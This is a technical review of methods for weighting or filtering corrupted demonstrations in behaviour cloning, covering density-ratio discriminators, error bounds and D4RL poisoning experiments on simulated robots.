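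Pandian and Baheri do not say how they feed a trajectory to their discriminator, so nobody can reproduce this step from the paper. One shortcut is to score each step and combine the scores, but the result depends on how they are combined. In the example above, averaging the logarithms of the step weights gives 1.01 for the typical clean run and 0.95 for the corrupted one, because averaging discards the evidence that accumulates across steps. Multiplying the step weights gives 3.6 and 0.005, which ranks the runs correctly, but 3.6 is above the largest possible weight of 1.67. An engineer could use the sum of the log-scores as the only input to a small second classifier trained on whole runs. This classifier would have only two parameters to fit, so a few dozen reference runs may be enough.

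For BC, the discriminator should take only states and actions as input. Pandian and Baheri's definition of a trajectory also includes rewards, and a discriminator that receives them could reject runs in which only the rewards are corrupted, even though these runs do not harm BC.

Giving each trajectory a single weight suits corruption that affects whole runs. If a sensor fails for 50 steps out of 1,000, a single weight either keeps the 50 bad steps or throws away 950 good ones. Scoring windows of a few dozen steps is a reasonable compromise, since it combines evidence from multiple steps and still localises the fault.

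### Which part of the ratio concerns wrong actions

The density ratio of a single step is the product of a state factor and an action factor:

p_clean(s, a) / p(s, a) = [p_clean(s) / p(s)] × [π_clean(a | s) / π(a | s)]

Here π(a | s) is the frequency of action a among the untrusted samples in state s. The state factor measures how typical the state is of clean runs, and the action factor measures how typical the action is in that state.

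Take two junctions, X and Y, with half the data corrupted. Clean drivers spend 90% of their steps at X and 10% at Y, and corrupted drivers do the reverse. At both junctions clean drivers brake 95% of the time and corrupted drivers brake half the time. The exact weights are:

| Sample | State factor | Action factor | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake at X | 1.8 | 1.05 | 1.89 |
| Accelerate at X | 1.8 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
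| Brake at Y | 0.2 | 1.74 | 0.35 |
| Accelerate at Y | 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Accelerating at X, which is usually wrong, has nearly three times the weight of braking at Y, which is usually right. The exact weights still produce the right policy, because the policy only chooses between actions at the same junction. Those actions share the same state factor, which cancels, so of the two factors only the action factor affects how often the policy brakes. A single cut-off for the whole dataset compares weights across junctions, where the state factor does not cancel. A cut-off of 0.5 would keep the acceleration at X and delete every sample from Y.

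A discriminator can also classify well while learning nothing about actions. If it used only the state, it would give weights of 1.8 at X and 0.2 at Y, which would leave the action frequencies at each junction unchanged. The policy would brake at Y only 54.5% of the time, as it would under plain BC. To test for this, an engineer can train a second discriminator on states alone. If it separates held-out data as well as the discriminator trained on both states and actions, the latter's weights probably contain little information about wrong actions.

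Li and colleagues met a related problem with Atari video games, where the state is an image. They found that a discriminator trained from scratch on the images worked less well than one that used the image features the policy network had learned. They suspected that the discriminator trained from scratch was fitting irrelevant background detail. In the version that used the policy's features, they represented each action with 512 numbers, the same as for the image. The best number of hidden layers also varied, from one for one kind of extra data to three for another, and they have no explanation for the difference.

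### What happens when the discriminator memorises

The proof that a memorising discriminator reduces ISW-BC to reference-only BC, Li and colleagues' Proposition 2, takes only a few lines. Let r(s, a) be the share of reference samples that equal a given pair, and u(s, a) its share of the pooled data, which includes the reference set. With a separate table entry for each pair, the discriminator's loss for that pair is −r log d − u log(1 − d). Its minimum is at

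d = r / (r + u), which gives the weight w = d / (1 − d) = r / u

Substituting this weight into the policy's loss gives

−Σ u(s, a) · [r(s, a) / u(s, a)] · log π(a | s) = −Σ r(s, a) log π(a | s)

The right-hand side is the loss of reference-only BC. Any pair absent from the reference set has r = 0, so it drops out of the loss.

The discriminator must be smooth, giving similar samples similar scores, if unfamiliar clean samples are to receive weight. Li and colleagues illustrate this with four points in a plane. Two trusted samples lie at (0, 1) and (−1, 0), a good untrusted one at (−½, 0) and a bad one at (0, −½). A lookup table would give both untrusted samples a weight of zero. A linear discriminator trained on the same points gives a point (x, y) the score −0.310x + 0.993y, and the weight is e raised to that score. The good sample gets a weight of 1.17, because it lies in the same direction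 from the origin as a trusted one, and the bad sample gets 0.61.

The order is right, but the bad sample gets about half the good one's weight. For the general case, Li and colleagues prove that a linear discriminator ranks all good samples above all bad ones if some linear rule on its input features separates the two groups and training ends close enough to that rule, relative to the margin of separation. They offer no method for finding such features, and the constants in the condition depend on the data, so an engineer cannot easily check it in advance.

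With neural networks, a gradient penalty encourages smoothness. It adds this term to the discriminator's loss, multiplied by a chosen strength:

(‖∇d(s, a)‖ − 1)²

The gradient ∇d measures how fast the output changes as the input changes. Keeping its length near 1 stops the output jumping from nearly 1 at a trusted sample to nearly 0 at a close neighbour. The penalty depends on the units of the inputs, so the states should be normalised first, as Li and colleagues did.

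In the first version of their paper, Li and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty on four simulated robots, with one expert run as the reference set. The noisy dataset had ten clean expert runs and five with random actions. The replay dataset was the training history of an agent that had reached expert level. Average scores, with the expert at 100, were:

| Penalty strength | Noisy dataset | Replay dataset |
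|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 6 |
| 1 | 64 | 94 |
| 10 | 57 | 93 |
| Reference-only BC | 38 | 38 |

Without the penalty, weighting did worse than ignoring the untrusted data. Proposition 2 predicts that pure memorisation would tie with reference-only BC, so memorisation cannot fully explain this result. Unlike a table, a network can give erratic scores between the points it has fitted. A few samples with huge weights may then have dominated training, since Li and colleagues mention a cap on the weights (of 5) only for the Atari games. Having some penalty mattered much more than its exact strength. DemoDICE, a related method, also improved with the penalty, from 31 to 49 on the noisy dataset. Pandian and Baheri describe no penalty of this kind, although a trajectory discriminator is particularly prone to memorising.

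### Allowing for clean samples among the untrusted ones

Xu and colleagues approach the problem through the labels. The untrusted set contains clean samples, yet the ordinary loss labels everything in it 0, so a discriminator that fits its labels perfectly rejects those samples too. Their correction comes from positive-unlabelled learning, which trains a classifier on examples of one class and an unlabelled mixture of both. Written with 1 − α as the clean share of the untrusted data, the loss is

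(1 − α) E_ref[−log d] + E_untrusted[−log(1 − d)] − (1 − α) E_ref[−log(1 − d)]

where E_ref and E_untrusted are averages over the two sets. The subtraction removes the part of the untrusted average that comes from clean samples. What remains is α times the average of −log(1 − d) over corrupted samples, so the discriminator learns to separate clean from corrupted without having seen a labelled example of corruption.

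With the correction, the discriminator's ideal output d is the probability that an untrusted sample is clean, (1 − α) p_clean/p, so the weight becomes d/(1 − α). In the disjoint case with α = 0.4, d is 1 for A, which gives the correct weight of 1.67. The old formula, d/(1 − d), would give an infinite weight.

With unlimited data, the ordinary loss doesn't need correcting, because its ideal output of 0.625 for A already accounts for the clean samples in the untrusted set. The correction also doesn't prevent memorisation. A discriminator that can tell every reference sample from every untrusted one still lowers the loss by giving them 1 and 0, and the subtracted term then makes the loss fall without limit. A common safeguard is to stop the estimated loss on corrupted samples from falling below zero. The correction also needs a value for α, which is rarely known, and Xu and colleagues treat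 it as a setting to tune.

DWBC weights an untrusted sample by 1/(1 − d) rather than d/(1 − α), and limits d to between 0.1 and 0.9. The weights run from 1.1 to 10, so even a sample with the lowest discriminator score keeps a ninth of the weight of one with the highest. That is mild for a defence against poisoning, whereas Weighted BC allows a ratio of 2,000 to 1.

### A regulariser for small reference sets

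*How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* presents a method called RAIL for cases where the untrusted data far outnumbers the reference data. RAIL adds a rough estimate of the right answer to the discriminator's loss:

L_reg = average of (d(s, a) − p_E / (p_E + p_S))²

Here p_E and p_S are the estimated densities of the pair (s, a) in the expert and supplementary data. Each is the product of a state density and an action probability. The state density comes from a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the states as overlapping bell-shaped clusters. The action probability comes from a BC policy trained only on the corresponding dataset. The regulariser has full strength for the first 10,000 training steps and then fades slowly, because its target is only approximate.

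The paper's theoretical argument concerns class imbalance. With β supplementary samples for every expert one, the ordinary loss leads to d = p_E / (p_E + β p_S), which is too low, and a strong regulariser raises it back towards the correct value. Balanced batches remove this bias without extra computation, as does averaging the loss over each dataset separately. RAIL may be more stable than those fixes, because a density model can guide the discriminator when a small reference set gives it noisy information.

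The evidence is encouraging but limited. With 10,000 expert demonstrations, adding the regulariser to ISW-BC's discriminator raised scores on all four simulated robots, by between 3.2 and 5.6 points:

| Robot | ISW-BC | With RAIL's regulariser |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 82.5 | 88.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| Walker2d | 73.9 | 78.4 |
| Ant | 66.8 | 71.4 |

The supplementary data ranged from random to near-expert behaviour, but none of it had corrupted action labels. The method also assumes that supplementary demonstrations visit states that the expert does not, and the paper warns that it may not apply where runs are confined to a limited set of states. This assumption does not cover wrong actions in the expert's own states, which are the most harmful kind of corruption for BC. The target also depends on a policy cloned from the reference set alone, so a set too small to train a good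 policy may also be too small to produce a good target.

### Estimating the ratio without a classifier

Instead of training a classifier, one can estimate a density ratio directly by fitting a function r(x) to it. The best-known direct methods are KLIEP (the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure) and least-squares fitting. Pandian and Baheri use a classifier, but cite a least-squares method by Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama as background.

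| Estimator | What it optimises | Ideal result |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic classifier | Minimises E_ref[−log d] + E_untrusted[−log(1 − d)] | d/(1 − d) = p_ref/p |
| KLIEP | Maximises E_ref[log r], with E_untrusted[r] fixed at 1 | r = p_ref/p |
| Least squares | Minimises ½ E_untrusted[r²] − E_ref[r] | r = p_ref/p |
| Relative ratio | Least squares, with a share β of reference data mixed into the untrusted data | r = p_ref / (β p_ref + (1 − β) p), at most 1/β |

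KLIEP guarantees that the weights average 1 over the data it was fitted to, whereas with a classifier the engineer has to check this afterwards. Least squares is fast when r is a weighted sum of fixed functions, such as bumps centred on the reference samples, because the best coefficients then come from solving one set of linear equations. However, it can produce negative weights, which the engineer has to raise to zero. The bumps also rely on distances between samples, and distances between raw images are a poor measure of similarity of behaviour. A logistic classifier works with any network architecture, which is probably why the imitation methods use one.

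The relative ratio avoids extreme values by mixing some reference data into the denominator. Contaminated demonstrations already include clean data, with the clean fraction 1 − α in the role of β, and ISW-BC adds a little more by pooling the reference and untrusted sets. For a small problem with a few dozen well-chosen features, estimating the ratio by least squares is worth trying as a check on the classifier. If the two estimates differ greatly, that would suggest the data does not determine the weights well.

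### When the two distributions lie far apart

Every estimator needs some overlap between the two sets of samples. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) shows why with two bell curves of width 1, centred at m and −m. The true log-ratio at x is 2mx, so its slope is 6 when m = 3. With 100 samples from each of these curves, there is about a 76% chance that every sample falls on its own curve's side of zero. When that happens, logistic regression can always lower its loss by making the slope steeper, so the estimated slope grows without limit. The paper therefore estimates the density ratio on learned features instead of raw inputs.

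*Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) calls such a gap a density chasm. In its one-dimensional test, the error fell only linearly as the number of samples grew exponentially, and the paper suggests that losses other than the logistic one may have the same weakness. *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (2022) shows that the loss also becomes flatter around its minimum as the distributions separate, so very different ratios fit almost equally well.

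The telescoping method constructs intermediate distributions between the two original ones, trains a classifier to estimate the ratio between each neighbouring pair and multiplies the estimates. Neighbouring distributions are harder to tell apart than the original two, which makes their ratio easier to estimate. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) objects that these classifiers are trained on intermediate samples but then applied to samples from the original two distributions. It replaces them with a single classifier that distinguishes several distributions at once.

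More recent methods follow a continuous path between the distributions. *Density Ratio Estimation with Conditional Probability Paths* (2025) tests one on bell curves whose centres differ by 4 in every dimension. That method was more accurate than an earlier path-based method after the same number of training steps, and each step took about 5 milliseconds instead of 15. But *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) reports that its own estimator may struggle when the distributions overlap little or not at all.

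The contamination problem is easier than these tests, provided the reference set is well chosen. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions, is the average log-ratio over samples from the first. For the bell curves at 3 and −3 it is 18. Between clean data and a mixture that contains a share 1 − α of clean data, it is at most log(1/(1 − α)), which is 0.5 when α is 0.4 and 1.6 when α is 0.8. Corrupted samples may lie very far from the clean ones, but their weights only need to be small, so it doesn't matter whether the true weight is 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁵⁰.

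The reference set may have been collected under different conditions from the untrusted data, such as on another robot, in another season or with a recalibrated sensor. The untrusted data then contains almost nothing that resembles the reference set, and the discriminator can separate the two perfectly. A more sophisticated estimator would recover the density ratio more accurately, but the ratio would be close to zero for every untrusted run, clean or not. It is better to collect new reference runs under the same conditions as the untrusted data.

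### Checks before training the policy

The most useful check is to score clean runs that the discriminator hasn't seen. If the reference set is small, the engineer can split it into five parts, train five discriminators that each leave out one part, and score each run with the discriminator that didn't train on it. The exact weights have an average between 1 and 1/(1 − α) over clean samples, so if the held-out runs average far below 1 while the training runs score highly, the discriminator has memorised its training runs.

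The untrusted runs need the same treatment, because a discriminator that memorises them pushes the weights of the clean ones towards zero as well. Splitting the untrusted data in half and scoring each half with a discriminator trained on the other prevents this, but requires one extra training run.

A histogram of the log-ratios shows whether the distributions overlap, since the log-ratios become extreme when the distributions share little support. The 2026 genomics paper recommends plotting one to detect failures. In a healthy case, the held-out reference runs form one cluster and some untrusted runs fall within it. If none do, either almost all the untrusted data is corrupted or the reference set does not match its clean part. Inspecting a few rejected runs by hand should show which.

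Calibration matters because the conversion to weights magnifies errors. In a balanced held-out set, about 60% of the samples that score near 0.6 should come from the reference set. If the correct output is 0.625, an error of 0.05 in either direction moves the weight from 1.67 to 2.08 or 1.35. With only 20 samples near a score of 0.6, the observed share has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so a small reference set can reveal only large calibration errors.

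Retraining the discriminator with several random seeds and different subsets of the reference runs shows how much the weights depend on chance. A weight that swings between the floor and the cap is unreliable. Averaging the outputs over seeds reduces the variation, but if the weights vary mainly with the subset, the reference set is too small or too uneven.

Finally, the engineer can corrupt some held-out clean runs, for example by adding noise or a constant offset to their actions, and score the altered copies. The copies should get much lower weights than the originals. A discriminator that relies only on states will fail this test, because the states stay the same.

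## What the error bounds promise and what they assume

Pandian and Baheri prove two theorems about Weighted BC, both concerning the clean risk L_clean(π), which is the average of the policy's loss ℓ(τ; π) over clean trajectories. Training instead minimises the weighted loss on the N untrusted trajectories, L̂(π) = (1/N) Σ wᵢ ℓ(τᵢ; π). Theorem 1 bounds the gap between the two, and Theorem 2 uses that bound to compare the trained policy with the best available policy.

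### The two theorems

Theorem 1 holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every policy in the class at once:

|L̂(π) − L_clean(π)| ≤ 2C·Rad + BC√(2 log(2/δ)/N) + B(1 + C)² δ_d + B·E_clip

B is the largest loss that any policy can incur on a trajectory, and C is the cap on the weights. The first two terms are sampling error. Rad, the Rademacher complexity, measures how closely the losses of some policy in the class can match N random plus and minus signs. It is larger for more flexible classes and usually shrinks like 1/√N. Both sampling-error terms grow in proportion to C, because a trajectory with weight C can move the average C times as far as one with weight 1.

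The third term comes from the discriminator. Its error δ_d is the average gap, over the untrusted data, between the discriminator's output and the ideal output. The last term is the clipping bias, the average amount by which the cap and the floor change the exact weights w\*:

E_clip = E_p[max(w\* − C, 0) + max(ε − w\*, 0)]

Theorem 2 bounds the excess clean risk of the trained policy π̂, meaning how far its clean risk lies above the lowest in the class:

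L_clean(π̂) − min L_clean(π) ≤ 4C·Rad + 2BC√(2 log(4/δ)/N) + 2B(1 + C)² δ_d + 2B·E_clip + E_opt

Here E_opt is the optimisation error, the amount by which training misses the lowest possible weighted loss.

The proof of Theorem 1 starts from the identity L_clean = E_p[w\*ℓ], which splits the gap into two parts:

L̂ − L_clean = (L̂ − E_p[wℓ]) + E_p[(w − w\*)ℓ]

The first part is sampling error, the difference between a sample average and its expectation. Standard concentration inequalities bound it because each term wℓ lies between 0 and BC. The second part comes from errors in the weights. The weight d/(1 − d) has slope 1/(1 − d)², which reaches (1 + C)² at the cap. An error of 0.02 in d near the cap therefore changes the weight by about 0.18 when C is 2, but by up to 8.8 when C is 20. Clipping also adds bias, and multiplying by B converts errors in the weights into errors in the loss.

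Theorem 2 applies Theorem 1 twice, once to the trained policy and once to the best one, which is why most terms double. (The published sketch has a plus sign where the second application needs a minus. This does no harm, because Theorem 1 limits the gap in both directions.)

### Whether contamination drops out

Pandian and Baheri say the bounds are independent of the contamination fraction α if C is at least 1/(1 − α) and the floor is no higher than the smallest exact weight. The formulas do not contain α, but the first condition makes C depend on it. The table uses the smallest C that meets this condition. Its last two columns give terms of Theorem 2 for 1,000 trajectories and 95% confidence. The sampling term is the one with the square root.

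| α | C | (1 + C)² | Discriminator term if δ_d = 0.02 | Sampling term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 9 | 0.36B | 0.37B |
| 0.8 | 5 | 36 | 1.44B | 0.94B |
| 0.9 | 10 | 121 | 4.84B | 1.87B |
| 0.95 | 20 | 441 | 17.64B | 3.74B |

Every loss lies between 0 and B, so excess clean risk cannot exceed B, and a bound of B or more is vacuous. With a discriminator error of 0.02, the discriminator term alone reaches B at C = 4, which corresponds to α = 0.75. At α = 0.95, this term stays below B only if the error is below 0.0011.

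The paper's cap of 2 meets the condition only up to α = 0.5. Keeping that cap at higher contamination holds (1 + C)² at 9 but introduces clipping bias. In the disjoint case, this bias is 1 − 2(1 − α), so at α = 0.8 it is 0.6 and adds 1.2B to the bound. The bound becomes vacuous at α = 0.75, even with a perfect discriminator and unlimited data.

At α = 1, the untrusted data contains no clean trajectories and 1/(1 − α) is infinite. This violates the assumption that clean trajectories also occur in the untrusted data, with a bounded ratio. The theorems therefore provide no guarantee at α = 1 and cannot explain any returns that the method achieves there.

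A better proof could weaken the dependence on α but not remove it from Theorem 1. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, study the simpler problem in which the exact weights are known. For losses between 0 and 1, they prove that the largest gap between weighted loss and true risk is at least

√((E[w²] − 1) / 4N)

with some fixed positive probability, if the class contains a policy that always incurs a loss of 1. In the disjoint case E[w²] is 1/(1 − α). With 1,000 trajectories, the lower limit rises from 0.016 at α = 0.5 to 0.069 at α = 0.95, because fewer of the trajectories are clean.

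Cortes and colleagues also prove an upper bound whose leading term grows with √E[w²] rather than with the largest weight. At α = 0.95 this factor is about 4.5, compared with 20 in the sampling term of Weighted BC.

### Why a vacuous bound need not mean a bad policy

Suppose that, in the disjoint case with α at 0.95 and C at 20, the discriminator's output is 0.02 too low on every A and 0.02 too high on every B. Each A then has a weight of 13.8 instead of 20, and each B has a weight of 0.02 instead of 0. The total weight is 0.05 × 13.8 = 0.69 for A and 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019 for B. The policy therefore chooses A with probability 0.97, even though the discriminator term of Theorem 2 is 17.64B.

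Much of this discrepancy arises because the proof applies the steepest slope, (1 + C)², to every trajectory. Corrupted trajectories, which make up most of the data at α = 0.95, have outputs near 0, where the slope is close to 1.

The theorem also compares the weights with the exact ones on an absolute scale, although only their relative sizes affect which policy is best. The clipping term is therefore large even in the disjoint case, where the cap hardly changes the best policy.

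One can correct for this by comparing the weights with c·w\* instead of w\*, for any positive c, and dividing the resulting bound by c. Choosing c = C(1 − α) removes the cap's bias in the disjoint case. The sampling terms then contain C/c, which equals 1/(1 − α), so the bound still depends on α. However, at α = 0.8, c is 0.4, so the discriminator factor becomes 9/0.4 = 22.5, compared with 36 if the engineer raises C to 5. The low cap therefore has the better guarantee when corrupted runs are easy to tell from clean ones. When clean and corrupted behaviour overlap, no single c removes the bias.

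### When corruption strikes single steps

In these theorems, α is the fraction of whole trajectories that are corrupted, and a single bad step makes a trajectory corrupted. If each step is bad with probability q, independently of the others, a trajectory of H steps is clean with probability (1 − q)^H. When q is 1%, 37% of 100-step trajectories are clean, and the required cap, 1/(1 − α), is 2.7. For 1,000-step trajectories, the length of a HalfCheetah run, the clean share is 0.004% and the required cap is about 23,000.

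When errors are scattered through the recordings, any method that learns from them can need an extremely large amount of data. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider a demonstrator who takes a random action at a fraction q of steps and continues from the resulting state. They prove that, in the worst case, the amount of data needed to match the clean demonstrator grows like (1 − q)^−(H+2), even when the learner knows q and the distribution of the random actions. If the learner can instead ask the noisy demonstrator what to do in the states it reaches, the amount grows only polynomially in H.

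They tested this by training a small language model to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out the intermediate results. Each symbol from the expert had a 20% chance of being random, and after the first error all the remaining symbols were random. Behavioural cloning learned nothing from more than a million interactions with the expert, while the interactive method reached perfect accuracy.

The exponential lower bound applies to learners without trusted data. An engineer with a reference set can use reference-only BC, which requires an amount of data that does not depend on q. Weighting steps or short windows can also help if the errors came from a faulty recorder and the demonstrator's actual actions were sound.

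### The other assumptions and how to repair them

**Bounded loss.** The theorems require 0 ≤ ℓ ≤ B, but continuous actions violate both bounds. For a Gaussian policy with a standard deviation of 0.1, predicting a one-dimensional action exactly gives a loss of −1.4, because the density there exceeds 1. A prediction that is off by 1 gives a loss of 48.6. The loss has no upper limit if the prediction is unrestricted and no lower limit if the standard deviation is adjustable.

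Fixing the width and keeping actions and predictions between −1 and 1 makes the loss bounded again, but the bound is very large. The loss for each number in an action can then vary by 200. A HalfCheetah action has six numbers and a run has 1,000 steps, so B is 1.2 million. Even the best discriminator term in the table, 0.36B, would allow a typical error of 1.2 in each number, when the largest possible error is 2.

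*Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions* (2013) proves bounds that require only a bounded moment of the loss, such as its average square. These would fix the sampling terms but not the discriminator and clipping terms, which also contain B. In those terms, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality could replace B·E|w − w\*| with √E[(w − w\*)²] × √E[ℓ²]. The new expression depends on the average squared error of the weights, so rare large errors matter more.

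**The floor must be below every exact weight.** A positive floor cannot meet this condition in the disjoint case, because the exact weight is zero for any trajectory that clean demonstrators never produce. This introduces a bias of at most ε on average, which adds at most 0.002B to the bound in Theorem 2 when ε is 0.001. Setting the floor to zero removes the bias.

The bounds assume that the reference set is drawn from the clean distribution. If a share ρ of the reference distribution is corrupted, the weights produce the wrong average, which adds at most Bρ to the error in Theorem 1 and at most 2Bρ to the error in Theorem 2. If one reference run in ten is bad, the error in Theorem 2 grows by up to 0.2B, and collecting more untrusted data does not reduce this. The same reasoning applies to reference runs from a different operator or season, with ρ replaced by the total variation distance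 between the reference and clean distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event.

The concentration step assumes that the weighting function is fixed before the N trajectories are drawn, but Weighted BC trains its discriminator on those same trajectories. This matters in practice because δ_d is an average over the whole untrusted distribution, not over the training sample. A discriminator that has memorised the untrusted trajectories could have a small error on new ones while giving every trajectory in the dataset the minimum weight.

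The two-half scheme from the previous section fixes the proof as well as the weights, because neither discriminator depends on the runs it scores. The theorem then holds for each half with N/2 in place of N. Alternatively, one can prove a bound that holds for every possible discriminator at once, which adds a term for the discriminator's complexity.

The bounds assume a known discriminator error, δ_d. Pandian and Baheri list discriminator accuracy among their assumptions, but they only define δ_d and set no limit on it. The size of the reference set largely determines δ_d but appears in neither theorem, so an engineer cannot use the bounds to work out how many runs to check. Measuring δ_d is also hard, since the discriminator's ideal output is unknown. A calibration test near a score of 0.6 needs about 600 held-out trajectories for a standard error of 0.02, and calibration is only part of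 accuracy.

### A bound on lost return for ISW-BC

Li and colleagues bound the return itself, under stricter conditions. Their Theorem 3 concerns a deterministic expert and a policy with a separate table entry for each state and time step. A sample is good if the expert visits its state and would take its action there, and bad otherwise. The theorem assumes separability, meaning that some linear function of the discriminator's input features is positive for every good sample and negative for every bad one.

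Training must also end close enough to such a rule. The exact condition is

√(2(L(θ̄) − L(θ\*)) / τ) < Δ / K

Here θ̄ is the separating rule with the widest margin Δ, θ\* is the rule learned in training, and L is the discriminator's loss. The curvature constant τ measures how fast the loss rises away from its minimum, so the left side limits the distance between the two rules. K is the distance in feature space between the lowest-scoring good sample and the highest-scoring bad sample under θ\*. In the four-point example from the previous section, the left side is 0.52 and the right side is 1, so the condition holds.

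Under these conditions, the expected gap in return between the expert and the ISW-BC policy is at most of order

|S|H² / (N_E + N_S/μ)

where N_E is the number of expert trajectories and N_S the number of supplementary ones. The coverage constant μ compares how often the expert and the supplementary policy produce each of the expert's state-action pairs. It is the largest such ratio over all expert states and time steps.

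The proof first uses the condition to show that every good sample has a higher weight than every bad one, so some threshold on the weights keeps all the good samples and removes all the bad ones. The policy then takes the expert's action wherever the data contains a good sample. It can go wrong only in expert states missing from the data, and these become rarer as the number of trajectories grows. Summing the probabilities of missing each state gives the bound, with a constant of 4/9.

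With N_E = 1, N_S = 100 and μ = 5, the denominator is 1 + 100/5 = 21. The bound is therefore 21 times smaller than the one for reference-only BC, equivalent to having 21 expert runs instead of one. If a fraction α of the supplementary runs is corrupted and the rest come from the expert, μ is at most 1/(1 − α). This maximum is 5 when 80 of the 100 runs are corrupted, so the 21 effective runs correspond to the one trusted run plus the 20 clean ones.

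The improvement in the bound is easier to interpret than its absolute value. With 20 states and 10 steps, the bound falls from 889 to 42, but both values exceed 10, the most any policy can lose. Reducing the bound to 1 would take about 4,440 supplementary runs. The constant μ depends on the worst-covered state. If the expert's action in one state appears 1,000 times less often in the supplementary data than in the expert's own behaviour, 100 supplementary runs count as only a tenth of a run, however well they cover everything else.

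Theorem 6 covers a faulty recorder that replaces actions with random ones. Its bound has the same form, with N_S/μ replaced by the expected number of intact supplementary runs, so it has no term that persists as the data grows.

Separability is the hardest condition to meet. It fails if two samples have the same features but only one is good, for example when the features omit the detail that distinguishes a right action from a wrong one. The proof also depends on the correct threshold, which Li and colleagues say is hard to know in advance. Their experiments used no threshold, so the theorem does not strictly cover them.

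### From clean risk to return

Theorem 2 of Weighted BC bounds how much the trained policy's clean risk exceeds that of the best policy in its class. A small excess does not guarantee a good return, because the best policy may be poor if the class cannot represent the demonstrators' behaviour, and the demonstrators may be mediocre.

For a deterministic expert whose policy belongs to the class, Foster and colleagues provide a link. If R is the largest possible total reward, they prove that

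V_expert − V_policy ≤ 4R × D²

where D² is the squared Hellinger distance between the trajectories that the two policies produce. This measure of difference runs from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions that never overlap. It is never larger than the excess clean risk, so 4R times the bound in Theorem 2 also limits the lost return.

The first step of the proof gives a simpler bound for discrete actions. The policy loses at most R times the probability that it departs from the expert's actions at any point in the run. That probability is at most 1 − e^(−L), where L is the clean risk. If a policy gives the expert's action a probability of 99% at each step, L is about 1 over 100 steps, and the chance of at least one mistake is 63%. In a task where any mistake is fatal, the policy would lose that share of the return. To keep the loss below 10%, L must be at most about 0.1 for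 the whole run.

Theorem 2 is far from giving such a guarantee. Suppose the policy assigns every action a probability of at least 0.0001, so the loss over 100 steps is at most B = 921. With C = 2, the discriminator term is below 0.1 only if δ_d is less than about six in a million.

The link between D² and loss is weaker when the expert behaves randomly. The leading term in Foster and colleagues' bound then depends on the square root of D², so a D² of 0.01 permits a loss of 0.24σ, where σ measures how much the expert's random choices affect its return. For a deterministic expert, the same D² permits a loss of 0.04R.

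The bound can become useless when actions are continuous. If two deterministic policies always choose slightly different actions, their trajectories never overlap, so D² is 2 and the bound is 8R. Simchowitz and colleagues show that no learner can avoid this by estimating a deterministic expert more accurately in Hellinger distance.

They explain the exponential growth of errors with a pair of possible systems, each with its own expert. Each system is stable on its own and under its own expert, but unstable under the other's expert. The demonstrations do not reveal which system the learner faces, so a policy that imitates them closely risks destabilising the system. In a simulation of such a system, taking random actions and taking no action initially caused larger errors than the learned policies, but those errors did not accumulate, and both strategies eventually outperformed every learned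 policy.

Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain BC avoids the worst compounding of errors if the expert keeps the system stable and the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out around the usual path. Exact density-ratio weights preserve that spread. A discriminator that accepts only the runs closest to the reference set would reduce it, and the policy could become less able to recover from small errors even if its clean risk on typical runs were very low.

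## Results of the 2025 poisoning experiments

The theorems exclude α = 1 and give only weak guarantees at high contamination, so the case for Weighted BC as a defence against poisoning rests mainly on Pandian and Baheri's experiments. They report very good results, but several are hard to reconcile with the method as described or with the datasets the paper names.

### The D4RL benchmark

The experiments use D4RL, a public collection of datasets for offline reinforcement learning (RL), which learns a policy from recorded actions and rewards without further trial and error. Each dataset comes with a simulator, so researchers can train a policy on the recordings and then measure the return it earns in the simulator (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, *D4RL*, 2020). Pandian and Baheri chose four simulated robots: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged HalfCheetah and Walker2d, and the four-legged Ant.

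For each robot they used the "medium" dataset. To make one, Fu and colleagues trained a policy with a standard RL algorithm, stopped the training early and recorded a million steps. The recordings therefore show competent behaviour that is well short of expert level. D4RL also defines a normalised score:

score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

A policy that acts at random scores 0 and the reference expert scores 100. *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* and *Skill Decision Transformer*, both from 2023, list the returns of the recorded medium runs:

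| Robot | Runs | Average return | Best return | Expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,000 | 4,770 | 5,309 | 12,135 |
| Hopper | 2,186 | 1,422 | 3,222 | 3,234 |
| Walker2d | 1,190 | 2,852 | 4,227 | 4,592 |
| Ant | 1,202 | 3,051 | 4,187 | about 3,900 |

The first three expert references come from Fu and colleagues. The one for Ant follows from the normalised scores in *Skill Decision Transformer* (2023).

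### How the experiment worked

Pandian and Baheri corrupted a fraction α of the training trajectories (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0). They applied one kind of corruption at a time: action noise of 0.8 times the typical action range, state noise of 0.05 standard deviations, shuffled next states or inverted positive rewards. Four robots, four corruptions and five levels make 80 combinations. The reference set held 20% of the expert trajectories, none of which appeared in the training data.

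The experiments compared Weighted BC with plain BC and two offline RL methods, neither of which was designed for corrupted data. Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) learns how valuable each action is, but chooses only among actions that resemble the recorded ones. Behaviour-regularised actor-critic (BRAC) also learns from rewards and penalises the policy for departing from the recorded behaviour.

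Each trained policy was scored over 50 runs in a clean simulator, and the results are averages over five random seeds. A single fixed seed determined the corruption, so every method trained on the same corrupted data. This makes the comparison fairer, but the error bars leave out variation due to which trajectories were corrupted.

### The reported results

The text of the paper gives these figures:

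| Corruption | Weighted BC | Plain BC | BCQ and BRAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions (HalfCheetah, α = 1) | Above 10,000 | About 2,500 | Below 2,500 |
| States (Walker2d) | 6,000 to 6,500 at every α | Falls from 6,500 to 4,500 | BRAC fails at α = 0.4 |
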